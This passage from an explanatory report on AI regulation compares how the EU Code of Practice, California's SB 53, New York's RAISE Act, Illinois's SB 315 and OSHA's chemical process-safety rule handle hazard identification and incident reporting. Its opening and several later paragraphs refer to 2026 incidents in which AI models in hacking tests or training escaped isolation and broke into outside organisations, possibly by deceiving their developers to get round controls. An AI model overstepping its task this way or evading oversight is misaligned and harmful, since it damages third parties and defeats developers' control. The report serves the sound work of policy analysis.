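Both fit the same hazard, however, because in each case a model that could attack computers was able to reach systems outside its task. OpenAI's escape in September nearly fits it too, although that model was in training and not taking a hacking test. This is a good reason to describe hazards at the level of the whole system, as Leveson and Thomas advise. A company that had listed the general hazard could have derived a requirement covering all of these cases, which is to check that a run is isolated before it starts and throughout the run, and to stop it automatically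 if the isolation fails.

Anthropic's framework did not list this hazard either. Version 3.4 had no cyber threshold, and breaking into three organisations during a test falls far short of its misalignment threshold. Two leading companies had such accidents within a few months, which makes it harder to dismiss OpenAI's as a freak event.

A hazard this broad is easy to list, but listing it would not have revealed the misconfiguration or the software flaws. Someone would still have had to look for the causes in each company's own systems. Other companies could learn more from these accidents if they knew the causes in detail. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations to find the causes of misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs encouraged it, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

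OpenAI has since begun testing for parts of the hazard. Its evaluations of the GPT-6.2 models, described in *How we measure alignment*, test whether agents attack infrastructure outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

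## What laws and standards require on identifying hazards

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to use a recognised method to look for the hazard behind their 2026 breaches, and none does now. The European rules come closest, because companies that sign up to them must follow a set process for identifying risks and describe it to a regulator. American state laws require companies to publish a framework, but not to explain how they identified the dangers it covers. A 1992 rule requires US chemical plants to use an accepted method of hazard analysis.

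### The EU's structured process

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this in some other way.

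Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026.

A *systemic risk* is one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text hosted by an AI safety nonprofit, sets out how a company must identify such risks:

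1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must take account of general research, incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it, and what the risk might come from.
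3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds four risks whatever the first three steps produced: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The company must then write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. The Code leaves the number and detail of these scenarios to the company, as long as they are "appropriate".

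The fixed list fills some of the unexplained gaps in the companies' frameworks. For example, Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the Code requires every signatory to define measurable levels of cyber risk, based at least partly on what its models can do. Anthropic would therefore have to define these levels in another document.

The Code gives companies good starting points for identifying dangers that aren't on the fixed list. It names 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's design or surroundings. Several fit the Hugging Face breach, including collusion between AI systems, access to tools and poor infrastructure security. A company that considered these sources carefully could have identified the hazard in advance.

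It might still have dropped the hazard in the third step, because a break-in at a single company may not be large enough to count as systemic. Timing is also a problem, because the Code requires the full process at least before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. Companies must keep assessing models during development, but they can use lighter tests.

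The first step mostly determines whether the Code requires a *method*, and it has the least detail. The Code specifies what information a company must consider when it compiles its list, but not how to derive the list from that information. Five types of risk and 37 sources make 185 combinations, but the Code doesn't require the company to work through them. Two companies could therefore both follow the process carefully and produce quite different lists.

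The requirements for the later steps are stricter. Companies must use "state-of-the-art" methods to model how each risk could lead to harm, and their tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. Most companies' frameworks scored zero for such a search in SaferAI's ratings. But the Code requires these tests for risks that the company has already identified, so they would reveal a new kind of danger only by accident.

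### Who checks the process

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that describes how it identified risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory may redact this report only where national security laws require it. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

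This arrangement would deal with the objection that companies may use good methods without publishing them, but only for the regulator. Outsiders still have to rely on the published frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) usefully compares the Code's process with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but it can't show what a company has told the AI Office in confidence.

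The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Commission's powers as requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough people to use these powers well. In a statement published with the Code, they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also wrote that nobody there had the job of following the latest AI developments and working out what they meant for the Office. A regulator in that position could confirm that a company had described its process, but would struggle to tell whether the process had missed anything.

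### What California requires in a framework

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, relies on publication. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach". Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

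- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations
- reviewing the risks and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
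- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

None of these ten subjects is a search for hazards. The thresholds help a company identify which models are dangerous, but only after it has decided what kinds of danger to test for. Identifying incidents means noticing that something has already gone wrong. A company could cover all ten subjects fully and honestly without explaining how it drew up its list of dangers.

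One reason may be that the legislature had already drawn up a list. SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
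- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal gang used a model to plan an attack on a power grid and directed the model at each stage, the attack would probably fall outside the second item, even if it did $5 billion of damage, because people meaningfully oversaw the model. The first item covers help for human attackers, but only with weapons. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of cyber harm counts only attacks by people using AI, so the law's definition may exclude much of that harm.

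The definition sets a better baseline for uplift. It excludes harm from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

The law could still indirectly introduce a method for identifying hazards, through the standards that companies must address in their frameworks. According to the bill's official digest, available from CalMatters, a framework has to describe how the company "approaches" incorporating those standards. Under that wording, a company could write that it consults ISO 31000 where appropriate and never search for hazards systematically.

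### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It requires companies to describe *in detail* how they handle the subjects in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. A sentence about consulting experts might be enough in California but not in New York. This requirement covers only thresholds, mitigations and the other listed subjects, so New York doesn't require companies to describe how they look for hazards either.

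Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A draft of California's bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

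The auditor in Illinois must have no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. If a company committed in its framework to two expert workshops a year, the auditor could confirm that they took place, but would not have to judge whether workshops were a good way to find hazards. If the company made no commitment to search for hazards, the auditor would have no such commitment to check.

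The audit could still reveal the kind of gap that Carlucci and colleagues found. The auditor must examine the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named senior staff to carry out its duties and given them enough authority. For example, the auditor might discover that nobody is sure who can stop a training run at night.

### Learning from accidents

All these rules require companies to report some accidents. Reports could help other companies find hazards, but only if they cover the right events and explain the causes.

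| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

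The Illinois law requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and a short description. Under the EU Code, a company must also describe the chain of events and its response. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must add an analysis of the root causes, including any safeguards that failed. An engineer at another company could learn much more from that analysis than from an Illinois report, but the Code doesn't require anyone to publish it.

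The American laws might not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach. Three of their four types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The breach injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it did $1 billion of damage. The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether the agents' behaviour met that description.

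The EU Code lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches a company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It also requires a company to reassess its framework after near misses, if they suggest its risks are no longer acceptable. This second requirement could matter more than the reporting deadline, because the alert of 27 June was a chance to learn from an escape before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

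### How chemical plants must look for hazards

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to plants that handle large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. It requires the employer to carry out a *process hazard analysis* using at least one method from a list that includes What-If, Checklist, HAZOP, FMEA, Fault Tree Analysis and "an appropriate equivalent methodology".

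The last item gives the employer a choice, but the rule sets conditions on how to do the analysis. The team must include someone with experience of the particular process and someone who knows the chosen method. The team must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, human factors, and what would happen if the plant's controls failed. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations, record how it did so, let employees see the analysis, and repeat or update it at least every five years.

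The rule also requires the employer to consider the safety effects of most changes to a process before making them. An AI company with a similar duty would have to ask whether three more weeks of training had made its test results outdated.

| Rules | Must the company search for hazards? | Must it use an accepted method? | Who can see how it searched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, for systemic risks | No, but it must follow a set process | The AI Office |
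| California and New York | Not explicitly | No | Anyone, if the company chooses to publish it |
| Illinois | Not explicitly | No | The auditor, if the framework covers it |
| US process safety rule | Yes | Yes, from a list or an equivalent | Inspectors and employees |

The chemical rule also has gaps, since it exempts flammable liquids stored in ordinary unpressurised tanks, which is how petrol depots usually store petrol. In 2009 a tank at a depot in Puerto Rico overflowed and the vapour exploded. Regulators can therefore overlook a danger when deciding what a rule should cover, just as a company can when drawing up its own list.

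The rule also doesn't guarantee a good analysis. A legal duty to look for hazards works only if the company looks carefully and acts on what it finds. The rule covered BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005 after operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Nobody knows how many other accidents the rule has prevented, so this one doesn't show that it is useless.

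### What the standards add

ISO 31000, a voluntary standard, lets organisations choose their own techniques for identifying risks. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary and published in 2023, recommends that organisations map the context and risks of an AI system before measuring and managing those risks.

ISO/IEC 42001 is more demanding because an outside body can certify that a company meets it. The company must define a process for assessing AI risks in which repeated assessments would give consistent and comparable results. This is close to systematic hazard identification, but the standard covers every kind of organisation that makes or uses AI, from a bank that scores credit to a frontier developer. It doesn't specify which losses to start from or how to find the ways a frontier model could cause them.

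In October 2025, researchers at Oxford compared standards like these with the companies' frameworks and concluded that the standards are rigorous but abstract, while the frameworks are specific but less systematic. This seems right, and it suggests that the two could complement each other. Standards can require a company to identify sources of risk, but they are too abstract to include specific ones, such as a persistent model attacking another company when given an impossible task. The frameworks can describe in detail what level of hacking ability matters, but they don't explain how a company would notice a danger unrelated to hacking.

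Combining them would mean specifying details that neither kind of document now contains, such as which parts of a frontier company an analysis must cover, whether these include its own safety tests, and how soon to repeat the analysis after a model changes. Until then, a company can truthfully claim to follow a standard while doing very little to find new hazards.

### Should the law prescribe a method?

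A legal requirement would help with two problems that voluntary commitments make worse. One is competition, since a careful company loses much less by spending a month on hazard analysis if its rivals must do the same. The other is that California can fine a company for breaking a specific promise, so the safest legal choice is to say nothing about how it looks for hazards. Silence would no longer be the safest choice if the law required every company to describe how it does this.

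The main argument against prescribing a method is that nobody yet knows which one works best for frontier AI. Mylius's proposed trial would help answer this, but no company has published results from such a trial. If legislators had copied the list from the chemical rule, a company could comply by using FMEA alone, and would overlook many accidents in which no part fails. STPA isn't on that list, so it would have to qualify as an equivalent method.

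A rule like the one for chemical plants would also suit general-purpose models poorly. A plant's design changes slowly enough for a review every five years, but a developer may replace its model within months. No existing standard specifies how to analyse, from start to finish, a system with so many uses.

A law that prescribes a detailed method might also encourage companies to fill in worksheets that nobody acts on, because inspectors can count completed rows more easily than they can judge the quality of the analysis.

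These are good reasons not to write STPA or any other single method into law, but much weaker reasons not to require companies to choose a method, explain the choice and show a regulator what they found. The chemical rule already leaves the choice to the employer, and the EU Code already requires a description of the process. California could do part of this by adding an eleventh subject to its list, namely how the company searches for catastrophic risks it has not yet identified. If Illinois did the same, its auditors could check how companies conduct that search.
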